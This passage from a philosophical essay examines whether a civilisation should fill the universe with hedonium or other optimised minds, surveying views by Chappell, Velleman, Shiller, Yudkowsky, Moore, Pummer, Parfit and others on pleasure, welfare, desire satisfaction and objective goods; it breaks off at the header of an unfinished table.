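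Most philosophers think an experience cannot occur without someone to have it. If they are right, every pulse of bliss in hedonium has a subject, even if that subject lasts only as long as the pulse. Welfarism seems to exclude hedonium because such bliss looks like pleasure that is good for nobody, but requiring a subject would then not rule out any of it.

A welfarist could require a subject that lasts. Chappell leaves open whether a person's welfare matters in itself at each moment or over her whole life. On the second option, her moments are interchangeable, like the pleasures of a massage to the left foot or the right. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whom Chappell (2018) quotes, thinks they are not. Lazar gets up at all hours to take his dog outside, and he thinks that having a housetrained dog later will justify this burden without cancelling it.

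A mind that exists for one very good second has value whether moments count separately or whole lives count, because that second is its whole life. To exclude it, a welfarist would have to add that nothing can have welfare unless it persists, and she would again have to explain why one-second agonies are bad.

The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1991 that a life's value depends on its shape over time, and not only on how good each moment is. Suppose one life has welfare of 2, 4, 6 and 8 in its four quarters, and another has 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both add up to 20, but most people would rather have the life that improves. Velleman thought the order matters because of how events bear on each other. An engineer who raised pleasure a little every day would reproduce the upward trend but not those relations between events. Velleman compared two people who each have ten bad years of marriage followed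 by happiness. One divorces and marries someone else. The other works through the troubles and the happiness grows out of them, so the bad years were not wasted, even though both lives have the same levels of welfare in the same order.

A hedonist will suspect that the sums aren't equal, because people whose lives improve have more to hope for, and people who have worked through their troubles enjoy looking back on them. In Velleman's examples, the totals include these pleasures by stipulation, but that is hard to keep in mind while judging the two lives.

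If Velleman is right, the man in the proposal loop lacks something that more pleasure wouldn't supply. His joy is a response to a courtship that never happened. More detailed false memories might deepen his joy, but they wouldn't make the seconds in the loop the outcome of anything he had lived through. To meet Velleman's standard, a device would have to generate a life that included the earlier events, some of them bad, which would use energy and reduce the total pleasure. The table shows whose pleasure has value on each view.

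| Who has the pleasure | If experiences have value in themselves | If pleasure must be good for a subject | If pleasure must be part of a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, over eighty years | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The man in the proposal loop | Counts | Counts | Doubtful, since his moments lead nowhere |
| A one-second mind | Counts | Counts, if a momentary subject is enough | Doesn't count |
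| Nobody, if that is possible | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Velleman's own claim is milder than the one in the last column. He holds that a life's shape adds to or subtracts from its value, so the loop could still be worth something to the man in it. An engineer who accepted this would have to decide how much pleasure to give up for a better story, and nobody has proposed how to weigh the two.

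### Receptacles of value

Critics of utilitarianism have long complained that it treats people as containers. John Rawls wrote that it does not take the distinction between persons seriously. Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, described the view they object to as one in which sentient beings are like receptacles, and breaking one doesn't matter as long as its contents can be moved to another without spilling. Hedonium looks like the purest case, since the engineer would design the receptacle entirely for its contents.

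Welfarism answers part of the complaint, because a welfarist wants people to be happy for their own sake, but she might still treat them as interchangeable. Chappell imagines a utilitarian named Connie who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poison victims. Saving either would produce the same total welfare, so she feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens.

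Chappell agrees that something is wrong with Connie, but he accepts her arithmetic and blames her values. She has a single desire, for total welfare, and each victim is only a means of satisfying it. A better utilitarian would have a separate desire for each victim's welfare and would feel torn. If one of two victims had slightly more to gain, she would save that one but regret the other's death for that person's own sake. By contrast, someone who invests $5 and gets $10 back has nothing to regret. Chappell calls his view token-pluralistic utilitarianism, because each person's welfare is a distinct thing of value.

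Chappell (2018) reports in *Constitutive Instrumentality* that Lazar thinks Connie's view is a straw man. Total welfare is just everybody's welfare taken together, so Lazar doubts that anyone could value the total for its own sake and the parts only as means. The banknote example suggests that someone could, since a miser can want a fortune without caring about any particular note in it.

Chappell's answer convincingly defends the utilitarian's attitude, but it gives utilitarians little reason not to make hedonium, because it changes how they should feel about trade-offs without changing which ones they should make. In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell argues that torturing five people to death is five times as bad as torturing one, because each matters separately. By the same reasoning, a trillion blissful devices would be a trillion times as good as one, provided each has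 a subject.

The answer is harder to apply before the engineer has built anything, because nobody yet exists for whose sake she could act. Chappell discusses the same difficulty with possible children, and thinks a person can want Bill to have a happy child and separately want Max to have one, for the sake of the world, and can regret the absence of whichever child never exists. This is plausible for children, who would be different people, but less so for two identical devices, since it would be odd for the engineer to feel torn about which one to switch on. Chappell allows that merely possible people may be interchangeable, and he thinks every moral theory would then have to accept this. Once a device is running, though, his view requires concern for that particular subject, so an engineer who switched it off to reuse the parts would have something to regret.

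A reader of Chappell's blog post *equal vs identical value* (2009) described a position in between, on which it matters that people have the good experiences but not which people have them. Chappell agreed that people could then be replaceable without being mere receptacles. Someone who holds this view can reject the butterfly universe without objecting to replacing all of humanity with happier people.

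### Replacing the people who already exist

Converting an uninhabited galaxy into hedonium would wrong nobody, but converting an inhabited planet would harm its inhabitants and give them nothing in return. Going to the dentist makes sense because the patient who suffers now also benefits later. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, an article on utilitarianism.net, notes that utilitarians also weigh one person's harm against another's benefit, and explains the standard objection that nobody compensates the person who is harmed.

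Hedonium's bliss could compensate people for being turned into it only if they survived the change. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a 2024 commentary on a proposal to prepare artificial heirs in case of catastrophe, calls human extinction "benign" if the individuals live on as members of a new species. It discusses a leading theory of identity, according to which they could do so through a sufficiently strong chain of connected beliefs, desires, perceptions and memories. But hedonium without memories or plans wouldn't continue anyone's chain, so the button that turns humanity into hedonium would kill everyone.

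Chappell offers utilitarians a reason not to kill. Most of us would think it bad if someone died in the prime of life and a slightly happier substitute took her place. Chappell suggests counting her thwarted plans as a loss, in addition to the happiness she misses. Suppose she would have had 50 more units of happiness, her substitute will have 51, and her thwarted plans count for 10. Replacing her then makes the world 9 units worse.

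If hedonium yielded a hundred times as much pleasure from the same energy, it would produce 5,000 units in her place. With the seven-million-fold gain that ideal computers might allow, it would produce 350 million. Thwarting her plans would have to be extraordinarily bad to outweigh that much pleasure. Anyone who wants to rule out killing people for hedonium needs to appeal to a right not to be killed, or to some other limit that large totals can't override.

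Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should let itself die out so that artificial creatures with better lives can use the resources. This could happen in one generation or gradually, with each generation having fewer children. His proposal excludes killing, force and suicide. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out aging, cruelty and insatiable desires. He claims that dying out in this way would be good and decent of our species, but not that people have a duty to do it or that anyone should lose the right to have children.

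The argument depends on a principle about future generations. Shiller points out that most people think it would be wrong to warm the planet for a small gain now, even though the people who suffer later would owe their existence to that choice. Suppose one policy leads to a generation with welfare of 5 and another leads to different people with welfare of 9. Choosing the first makes no particular person worse off, so if it is wrong, the reason must be that the better generation was possible. Shiller thinks the same reason applies when the better generation is artificial. He concludes that we should greatly improve the welfare of future generations whenever doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us.

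Handing the planet over to hedonium might do considerable harm to the last humans. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people value, from research to singing, depends on expecting others to carry it on, and that many of us would despair if we knew that humanity was about to end. Shiller answers a similar worry by saying that the last humans would have the company of each other and of their artificial children. His reply has some force because the creatures he describes could fall in love, write novels and finish what we started. Hedonium wouldn't sing or do research, so it couldn't offer the last humans the same consolation.

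Shiller also considers the suggestion that we improve human beings instead. He thinks starting from scratch would probably be easier, and that even perfected human bodies would need too much food and space. But if artificial novelists should replace us because they get more welfare out of the same resources, something simpler could replace the novelists for the same reason. Shiller can resist this second replacement only if love and novels contribute to welfare in a way that bare pleasure can't match.

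He grants that something valuable would be lost if people used all of Earth's resources to make as many identical creatures as possible, however good their lives were. But he doubts that diversity is a reason to preserve a large human population, since engineers could design more varied creatures than evolution has produced. If the human species has value in itself, he thinks small communities would be enough to preserve it.

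*The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019) objects that people haven't waited for AI to do what Shiller recommends. According to the paper, language and writing are artificial, because everyone has to learn them, and they have already made human lives better. This is true, but the people whose lives improved went on having human children, so the example supports changing ourselves gradually. It gives Shiller no reason to think that replacing humans would be wrong.

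A mistake about consciousness would be more serious. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* asks how many of us would accept extra years of life as a sleepwalker who writes brilliant books that nobody consciously reads. It also imagines a world of programs like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which keep advancing science and culture with no conscious observer, and doubts that the existence of such successors would have much value. Shiller calls it very reasonable to doubt whether we could know that we had created artificial minds, but says this doubt doesn't affect the moral question. The doubt does matter for the decision, because humans couldn't correct the error once they had died out.

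*Eigenism* (2026) rejects replacing existing minds with new ones, even if the new minds are conscious and content. It holds that new minds come to matter to us by joining an existing community, and that individuals carry the most moral weight when they bring it something irreplaceable. It draws on a formula by the economist Lloyd Shapley that credits each member of a group with its average contribution over all the orders in which the members could have joined. Suppose a community gains 12 units from a skill that any one of a set of identical minds can supply. If there is only one such mind, it gets credit for all 12 units. With twelve, each gets 1, and with a trillion, each gets almost nothing.

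A galaxy of identical blissful devices would score very badly on this test, but so would many people. If moral weight depended on contributing something irreplaceable, a person would matter less if her neighbors could do everything she does, and a stranger in agony who contributed nothing might hardly matter.

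## Testing the claim that pleasure is the only good

If only pleasures that belong to a subject or a life have value, the engineer has to change her design, but she is still making only pleasure. The best-known objection to hedonium among writers on the far future is that pleasure is one good among many, so a universe containing only pleasure would lack most of what makes a universe worth having. Most philosophers who have written about intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself rather than through its effects, also think something besides pleasure has it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*. But people can want many things without all of them being good, and it is surprisingly hard to show that many things are good from the fact that people want them.

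### Pills for the joy of discovery

Yudkowsky's *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) begins with a conversation about pills that simulate the joy of scientific discovery. The futurist Greg Stock had predicted that such pills would one day exist, and Yudkowsky told him he would never voluntarily take one. When Stock answered that the pills would be far more fun than real research, Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

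His argument is about reasons for acting. A writer with a headache may take ibuprofen mostly so she can finish what she is writing, even though it also makes her feel better. Similarly, a scientist can enjoy a discovery without having made it only for the enjoyment. A hedonist therefore needs to show that happiness is the only thing that counts in the end, not just that it plays a part in all our decisions or even that it is the most important consideration in all of them.

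Yudkowsky doesn't think things can be good without anyone experiencing them. He says he wouldn't value a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody will ever see them. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if someone really discovers something and also enjoys it. He would be disturbed if people fell in love with mindless characters in a simulation, even if the people never found out. He also cares whether people became happy through their own efforts or because some outside power arranged it.

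*Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that losing just one human value could make the future almost worthless. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay a single optimized experience forever. A mind that wanted the right feelings but didn't care whether they corresponded to anything real would feel that it had helped a friend or found the perfect lover without having done either. A mind that didn't value experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

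How much a single loss matters depends on how the goods combine. Suppose a world scores 10 for pleasure, 10 for novelty and 10 for contact with reality. If its value is the sum, losing all the novelty reduces it from 30 to 20. If its value is the product, the loss reduces it from 1,000 to 0. Yudkowsky needs something like the product. Multiplying is plausible for consciousness, since few people think discoveries that nobody experiences are worth much, but it is less plausible for novelty. Most people would say that someone who relives the same perfect afternoon forever is missing something, but not that her life is worthless.

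### Boredom and Fun Theory

In a series of essays on what he calls Fun Theory, Yudkowsky asks how much fun the universe could contain and whether we would ever run out. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists essays on challenge, continuous improvement and living by one's own strength. It describes the series as part of the complexity of value thesis, the claim that what is worth wanting cannot be reduced to one simple quantity such as pleasure.

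The essay most relevant to hedonium is Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), which argues that human boredom is selective. Playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers forever would be boring, even if the pixels changed color slightly each time. But nobody wants to get bored with breathing, or with changing their mind when they see new evidence. Yudkowsky thinks we should look for novelty between these extremes, and that an activity is new if it can still teach us something. By this standard, the device with 100 on-off features produces nothing new, even though it never repeats a combination, because a new combination teaches us no more than a new pixel color does.

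Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent need not get bored, even though an agent that never tries anything new will miss better options. An agent that wanted only paperclips would look for better ways to make them at first, do less research as it found fewer improvements, and then keep using the best method it knew. (A hedonium engineer would do the same.) Boredom evolved because it made us explore, but we now value novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky writes that aliens who didn't might "just collapse themselves into orgasmium."

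One reader commented that he saw no reason not to, at least after we have met our other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere. Another pointed out that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. The first comment is the more serious challenge. If our taste for novelty is left over from how evolution made us explore, a civilization that could remove it would need a reason to keep it. We can't infer that something is good just because we desire it, even though explaining where the desire came from doesn't show that the thing is worthless.

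### From wanting many things to many things being good

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a later statement of the thesis, quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, as well as pleasure. Someone might say that we want freedom only because it makes us happy. The article suggests testing such claims by looking for another way to get the same result. Giving people a little more freedom may make them a little happier, but a powerful agent that cared only about happiness would do better to set a large number of brains to maximum happiness and ignore freedom. If we still want freedom after considering that alternative, we don't want it only for the sake of happiness.

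This is a good test of what people want, but revenge passes it too. Some people want revenge even when they know it will make nobody happier, and most philosophers wouldn't conclude from this that revenge is good in itself. A hedonist can likewise say that wanting freedom in a world where it no longer makes anyone happier doesn't make it good in itself.

The article also measures complexity by the amount of information needed to specify what is good, which is different from the number of goods. A pluralist might believe in only two goods, both easy to specify, while a hedonist, who believes in one, might need an enormously long program to tell a machine which physical states are pleasant. The thesis could therefore be true in this sense even if hedonism were true. This kind of complexity matters most for designing an AI's goals, and by 2011 Yudkowsky was arguing that an AI should learn human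 values in detail.

Arbital's general argument for the thesis comes from information theory. Fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes, so we should expect attempts to compress human values into a simple principle to fail. But this conclusion follows only if the truth about value resembles a string picked at random. The laws of physics are far simpler than the events they explain, and hedonists think the same is true of ethics. Arbital concedes that nobody can establish the thesis for certain without a metaethics, a theory of what makes claims about value true.

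One such theory is that things are good if we would still value them after thinking about them as well as we could. Yudkowsky's view is close to this, since he holds that any standard for improving on human values has to come from human brains. On this theory, there are many goods if our many wants survive reflection, though some probably wouldn't. A person who asks herself why she would mind enjoying one thing forever might find that her only reason is a wish to be someone who likes a challenge, and decide she could give up that wish. People might also reach different conclusions, in which case hedonium would be the best outcome by some people's standards and a disaster by others'.

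Alternatively, wanting something may be evidence that it is good, much as an apple looking red is evidence that it is red. The wide agreement on Frankena's list would then count against hedonism, unless something else explains the agreement better.

Even someone who values many things could end up making a lot of hedonium. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* accepts that our values are complex but distinguishes this from the claim that the future should be complex. Suppose nine goods each reach their full value once a civilization has devoted 1 percent of its resources to each, while pleasure keeps adding value at the same rate. After devoting 9 percent to the nine goods, the civilization should turn the other 91 percent into hedonium.

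### Moore's unseen worlds

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore proposed judging a thing's intrinsic value by imagining that it exists alone. He asked readers to compare two worlds that nobody has ever seen or ever will, one with the most beautiful mountains, rivers and sunsets they could imagine, and the other a heap of filth. Moore thought it was still better for the beautiful world to exist. If so, something can be good without containing any pleasure, and hedonism is false.

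Yudkowsky's screensaver is nearly the same case, and he gave the opposite answer. The two worlds are also hard to compare fairly, because anyone who pictures them is in a sense looking at them and may be responding to her own enjoyment or disgust. Moore himself thought unseen beauty was worth very little compared with beauty that somebody enjoys. In his *Ethics* (1912), he suggested that perhaps nothing is good in itself unless it includes some feeling.

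Moore's other argument starts from the oyster in Plato's *Philebus*. He says that a hedonist who agrees that pleasure is worthless when nobody is aware of it has admitted that pleasure alone isn't good, because awareness has to be added. This step is weak, because hedonists usually reply that a sensation the oyster isn't aware of isn't pleasure. The argument works better against hedonists like Bramble, who think we can have pleasures we don't know about.

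But the hedonist might say that the only good is consciousness of pleasure. Moore was sure that a world containing only that would not be very good, however much of it there was. He was describing what Shulman named hedonium more than a century later.

### Why a whole can be worth more than its parts

Moore had a further reason to distrust any argument from the value of pleasure in ordinary life to its value in bulk. He held that some wholes are organic unities, which means that the value of the whole differs from the sum of the values of its parts. A painting nobody sees is worth little, and so is the bare awareness of a person with nothing beautiful to look at, but the experience of seeing a beautiful painting may be worth a great deal. Suppose friendship works the same way:

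| What exists | Value |
|---|---|
| A friendship that nobody enjoys | 5 |
| The pleasure alone | 1 |
| The friendship and the pleasure taken in it | 100 |

If the friends stop enjoying each other's company, the value falls from 100 to 5. It would be a mistake to infer that the pleasure alone was worth 95, and Moore thought hedonists had made this mistake. They noticed that nearly everything very good includes pleasure and is much worse without it, so they attributed all the value to pleasure.

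The engineer makes the same mistake when she isolates pleasure as if it were the active ingredient and produces as much of it as she can. It is like trying to write the funniest possible book by filling it with punch lines, because removing the punch line ruins a joke. She expects 95 units of value each time and gets 1.

This alone doesn't rule out hedonium, because 1 is still more than 0. Suppose the energy needed for one enjoyed friendship could instead produce a million copies of the pleasure in the table. The hedonium is then worth 1,000,000 and the friendship 100. The friendship is better only if each isolated pleasure is worth less than 0.0001. A critic who relies on organic unities therefore has to claim that isolated pleasure is worth nothing or almost nothing, not just that it is worth less.

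She could also question the multiplication. A collection of a million blissful devices is itself a whole, so if Moore is right, it need not be worth a million times as much as one device. Its value could be limited, or it could even exceed the sum. Moore's principle doesn't settle which, so it takes away the hedonist's guarantee that more devices mean proportionally more value without replacing it with another rule. (An engineer could also try to mass-produce the valuable wholes, which the next section discusses.)

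### Other goods as sources of pleasure

Hedonists can explain why things other than pleasure seem good. Friendship, knowledge and freedom usually bring pleasure, so we learn to want them and eventually forget why, as a miser comes to want money he will never spend. Sidgwick argued that people who aim directly at their own pleasure often get less of it. If he was right, hedonists should expect the happiest people to care about other things for their own sake.

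This reply works well against anyone who treats Frankena's list as evidence, but less well against Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill, since he grants that the pill might be more fun. A hedonist could compare him to someone standing on a glass floor high above a street who is afraid even though she knows the glass will hold. But that person would admit that her fear is misplaced, while many people who refuse the pill have thought about it carefully and still think they are right.

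Pluralists can also reverse the hedonist's explanation that we value other things because they bring pleasure. Pleasure usually comes with food, company and success, so perhaps we think pleasure is good because it tends to accompany other good things. Evolution shaped our pleasures as well as our boredom, so a hedonist who claims pleasure is special needs evidence of its value that doesn't come from what we have learned to want.

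### Goodness as a feeling

In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Rawlette argues that we have such evidence whenever we feel pleasure. She imagines a scientist listing all the qualities in human experience. After the colors, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad." Rawlette concludes that being intrinsically good means having this good quality, and that if we had never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant, we wouldn't know what intrinsic value was.

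Moore argued against definitions of this kind that, whatever property someone proposes as the meaning of "good," we can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. "Is pleasure good?" seems like a real question in a way that "Is pleasure pleasant?" doesn't. Rawlette answers that "good" has several meanings. A pleasure can have terrible effects, so it makes sense to ask whether it is good all things considered. But if someone said that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way, we would suspect that she didn't mean what we mean by "pleasant."

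Rawlette also describes how Paul Brand tried to keep people with leprosy from injuring hands and feet that no longer felt pain. He made gloves and socks with pressure sensors that warned of danger, but the patients ignored the warnings. When he had the system hurt them in a part of the body that still had feeling, they switched it off. Rawlette takes this as evidence that a signal has to feel bad to motivate people as pain does. An attitudinal theorist could reply that the painful signal was bad because the patients wanted it to stop.

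Rawlette has a strong case that pleasure is good. A person in a warm bath knows it feels good without inferring this from other people's desires, and learning why evolution made warmth pleasant doesn't make the bath feel any less good. It is hard to find comparable support for the claim that novelty or knowledge is good.

Her case that nothing else is good is much weaker. If "intrinsically good" just meant "pleasant," then "Knowledge is good in itself, even when nobody enjoys it" should sound like a contradiction. It may be false, but it doesn't sound like a contradiction. We also learn only about a pleasure by examining it, so we can't find out that way whether a friendship and the pleasure taken in it are worth more together than separately.

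Suppose a torturer causes 100 units of pain and gets 5 units of pleasure from enjoying it. Rawlette accepts that his pleasure is intrinsically as good as an equal pleasure in nursing an injured bird, but says that the badness of his disposition, which harms other people, far outweighs it. If he and his victim are the last creatures alive and both die a moment later, though, his disposition can do no further harm. On Rawlette's view, the world is then 5 units better than if he had felt no pleasure. Moore thought that enjoying someone else's pain made things worse. If he was right, adding pleasure can reduce the value of a whole.

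### Lives full of knowledge and pain

Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, defends hedonism about well-being by showing that pluralists have a problem too. He considers lives with no pleasure and a great deal of pain, but also much knowledge, friendship and rationality. He thinks that if such a life contains enough pain, there is a limit to how good it can be for the person living it, and no amount of added knowledge would make it wonderful. Hedonists can easily explain this, because they think the extra knowledge adds nothing to well-being.

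A pluralist might say that knowledge can add unlimited well-being, but only if pain stays below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 units, and two lives are identical except that one contains 1,000 units of pain and the other 999. If we keep adding the same amount of knowledge to both, the second life gets better without limit while the first never passes its ceiling, so one unit of pain makes an arbitrarily large difference to well-being. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity and finds it very hard to believe. Requiring a minimum amount of pleasure as well doesn't solve the problem, because the same jump occurs at that minimum. Making the threshold vague helps only if the right theory of vagueness doesn't imply a sharp boundary somewhere.

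The pluralist could instead limit how much the other goods can contribute to any life. Pummer illustrates this with four painless lives, each with 100 units of pleasure:

| Units of other goods | What they add to well-being |
|---|---|
| 5 | 300 |
| 200 | 999 |
| 500 | 999.99 |
| 20,000,000 | 999.999 |

Going from 5 units to 200 adds 699 to a person's well-being, while going from 500 to 20 million adds less than 0.01. Pummer finds it implausible that these goods could matter so much in the first comparison and hardly at all in the second.

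A pluralist who accepts organic unities has a better answer. Perhaps knowledge and beauty contribute only when someone enjoys them, and make that person's pleasure worth up to ten times as much as bare pleasure. The theorems add nothing to a life without pleasure. One more unit of pleasure never adds more than ten times what a unit of bare pleasure would, so there is no hypersensitivity. The 20 million units of other goods add so little because someone with only 100 units of pleasure can't have enjoyed most of them. Pummer objects that one could gradually remove the pleasure from the enjoyment of beauty until only awareness of beauty is left, and then ask how much unlimited amounts of that awareness would add. This pluralist can answer that they would add nothing.

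But this answer makes it harder for her to reject hedonium. If enjoying a real friendship is worth at most ten times as much as the same amount of bare pleasure, hedonium is the better use of energy once it yields more than ten times as much pleasure per joule as the friendship does. To avoid this result, she would have to say that bare pleasure, including the pleasure a baby or a mouse gets from being warm, is worth almost nothing.

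Hedonium is lopsided in the opposite direction from Pummer's lives, with unlimited pleasure and no knowledge or friendship. Many people think there is a limit to how good such an existence could be, but Pummer's reasoning raises a problem for their view too. If adding a tiny amount of knowledge removes the limit, a tiny difference has unlimited importance. If it doesn't, pleasure must stop adding value at some point even in richer lives. Pummer notes that hedonists who think some pleasures are lexically superior to others also face hypersensitivity.

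Pluralists might object that someone in constant agony couldn't have much knowledge or friendship. Pummer replies that we can imagine a happy life full of both and then swap every pleasant feeling for an equally strong unpleasant one. He finds this possible partly because he favors a felt-quality theory of pleasure. If Pallies is right that feelings necessarily come with attitudes, the swap would also change what the person wants and does, and she probably wouldn't keep her friends.

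Pummer says that his argument doesn't yet establish hedonism, because similar arguments might support rival theories. A life with no satisfied desires and enough frustrated ones also seems limited in how good it can be, whatever else it contains. Someone could start from that claim and argue by the same steps that getting what one wants is the only good.

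## Applying the same optimization to desires and to objective goods

Someone who gives up hedonism but keeps the total view still has a quantity to maximize. Under desire-satisfaction theory, welfare consists in getting what one wants, so the engineer should produce as much satisfied desire per joule as she can. Under objective-list theories, she should instead maximize things like knowledge and friendship. The resulting utilitronium could be just as repetitive as hedonium.

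### An agent that wants a register to read 1

In *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, Dietz (2023) gives a standard formulation of the desire theory, on which a life is better the greater its balance of satisfied over frustrated desires. People want things that are hard to get, but an engineer can build an agent that wants something easy. Suppose the agent strongly wants a register, a memory cell that holds a 0 or a 1, to read 1. The engineer can keep this desire satisfied by setting the register to 1 and leaving it alone.

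*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) explains how to score such a life on a "summative" theory, which adds up a positive number for each fulfilled desire and a negative number for each unfulfilled one, according to its strength. Suppose a person has 40 desires fulfilled and 10 frustrated in a day, all of strength 5. Her score is 150. The agent has one fulfilled desire of strength 5, so it scores 5. But if it runs on a millionth of the energy the person needs, the same energy could support a million agents, with a total score of 5 million.

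How much the engineer has to build depends on which desires count. Parfit describes a man who meets a stranger with a fatal disease, strongly wants him to recover, and never hears of him again. If all desires count, the stranger's recovery makes the man's life go better. On that theory, the agents wouldn't need to detect the register, and one register could satisfy a trillion of them. Parfit finds this theory implausible and turns to one that counts only desires about one's own life. On that theory, each agent would need its own register. A stricter theory counts only desires about features of one's life that one can notice from the inside. Each agent would then have to experience the reading. The result might be hedonium, since Heathwood argues that one form of hedonism is a version of the desire theory.

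*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* similarly argues that satisfied preferences, like pleasures, could probably exist without a whole life around them. An agent sophisticated enough to have preferences might want to keep existing, which would make it wrong to switch it off, but an engineer could leave that preference out.

### Requiring informed or life-wide desires

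Counting only informed desires might not exclude the register agent. Parfit discusses a man, invented by Rawls, who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass even though he knows he could do important work in applied mathematics. The register agent could be like him. Most theories of this kind ask what a subject would want if it were informed, so even an agent that knows nothing passes if its desire would survive any amount of information.

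Sidgwick thought a person's good is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason. This standard could exclude the register only if some things are more worth wanting than others, and the theory then needs something like an objective list.

Parfit's own solution is to count only global preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. He imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. You wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you always have plenty. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, but going without would soon become very painful. Suppose your wish not to be an addict has strength 20 and the morning desire has strength 50. On a summative theory, the drug makes you 30 units better off every day, which Parfit finds implausible.

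Ignoring desires that people would prefer not to have doesn't help. Someone in great pain would prefer not to have her desire for it to stop, so ignoring that desire would imply that the pain isn't bad for her. Global preferences give a better answer. You would rather not be an addict, and you formed that preference having already taken into account the desire for the drug you would have each morning.

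This works because you had a view about your life before the first injection. The register agent has no earlier life, so the engineer can build it with a global preference for exactly the life it will have. The agent would need more hardware to represent its life as a whole and compare it with alternatives, so the engineer would end up making somewhat larger minds, each glad to have spent its life near a register.

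Parfit also uses global preferences to avoid a result like that of Haydn and the oyster. He would choose fifty wonderful years over an endless life that was always barely worth living. But the total view adds welfare across lives, so the engineer can replace the endless life with so many short ones that their total welfare exceeds that of the fifty years, even if each subject must globally prefer their life to the alternatives.

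Another repair is to discount trivial desires. In the example above, the agents outscore the person by about 33,000 to 1, so counting their desires at a thousandth of full strength still leaves them ahead by about 33 to 1. A large enough discount would reverse the result, but only until someone built agents that needed fewer resources. Counting trivial desires at zero would avoid this problem, but it requires a criterion for triviality. Neither weakness nor isolation from other desires will do, because the engineer can make the desire strong and add a few related ones. If the desire is trivial because registers aren't worth caring about, the theory again depends on a judgment about which things are worth wanting. Its defenders would also have to decide whether the grass-counter, or a devoted stamp collector, gains any welfare from satisfying their desires.

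### Denying that new satisfied desires are good

The philosopher Christoph Fehige rejects the idea that we do good by creating desires in order to satisfy them. He asks whether we would do Kate a favor by painting the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and giving her a pill that makes her wish it were red. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he argues that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, and that a frustrated one is worse than either. He calls this view antifrustrationism, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his summary: "We don’t do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." Peter Singer compares the idea to a ledger in which creating a desire enters a debit and satisfying it cancels the debit.

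A trillion register agents are then worth nothing, however strongly they want what they have, and the chance that a register might fail is even a slight reason not to build them.

The same accounting applies to people. Suppose a child would have 10,000 satisfied desires and 3 frustrated ones, all equally strong. On a summative theory, her life is worth 9,997. On Fehige's, it is worth −3, so it would be better not to create her. Dietz points out that, on this view, even a perfectly satisfied life would be no better for someone than never having been born. Fehige accepts this, but it isn't why most people who dislike the register agents dislike them.

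Dietz looks for a less pessimistic theory that still gives us no reason to create satisfied desires. He imagines that someone hypnotizes a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French epic. The hypnosis may not have done her any good, but now that she wants the book, getting it would benefit her. A bystander who knew about the hypnosis in advance could also benefit her by ordering the book early. A theory that ignores all implanted desires can't explain either benefit.

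The most promising theory Dietz finds makes welfare relative to whoever is assessing it. An assessor ignores a desire only if its existence depends on what the assessor does now. An engineer deciding whether to switch on a trillion register agents would therefore see no benefit in doing so. A colleague with no control over the switch would see an enormous benefit, and so would the engineer a moment after switching them on. Dietz considers this relativity a serious drawback, and it seems especially bad for a civilization trying to agree on how to use a galaxy.

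Creating a satisfied desire does sometimes seem to benefit someone, however. Introducing a friend to a hobby she will come to love looks like a favor. A newborn has no desires about the distant future, yet death seems bad for the newborn partly because of everything the child would have come to want and get. Nearly everyone would also object to building agents that want a register to read 1 when it will always read 0. Someone who thinks creating those agents is bad, but creating agents with the same desire satisfied is neutral, needs to explain the difference.

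### The smallest life with knowledge, friendship and achievement

Parfit's examples of objective goods include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and being aware of true beauty. Providing all of these seems to take much more resources than satisfying a desire about a register, but an engineer can still look for the smallest system that has them all.

Friendship requires at least two minds, so suppose someone builds a pair of small minds in a simulated room and gives each of them half the clues to a puzzle. They fail a few times, learn to trust each other's reports, and finally solve it. Each remembers the other's help and cares how the other is doing. They have well-founded true beliefs, a success that took effort, and a relationship with some history. If the minds are conscious, it is not obvious that they lack knowledge, achievement, or friendship.

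Many people will say this isn't real friendship. They may be right, and the engineer can ask what is missing. If friends must have known each other for years, or have stood by each other at some sacrifice to themselves, she can add that history. Each requirement increases the resources needed to make the minds, but doesn't give her a reason to stop copying minds that meet it.

How the theory combines goods matters as much as which goods it lists. If their values add up, an engineer can specialize in whichever good takes the fewest resources to produce, perhaps by building minds that know one digit of pi each. A theorist can prevent this by requiring a combination of goods. For instance, the scarcest good in a life could determine the life's value, or a life could count for nothing until it has enough of every good. The table compares four designs that the engineer could build with a million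 units of energy. All the numbers are invented, and the last three columns give the total value of everything she builds.

| Design | Number built | Knowledge, friendship and achievement in each life | If goods add up | If only the scarcest good counts | If each good must reach 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
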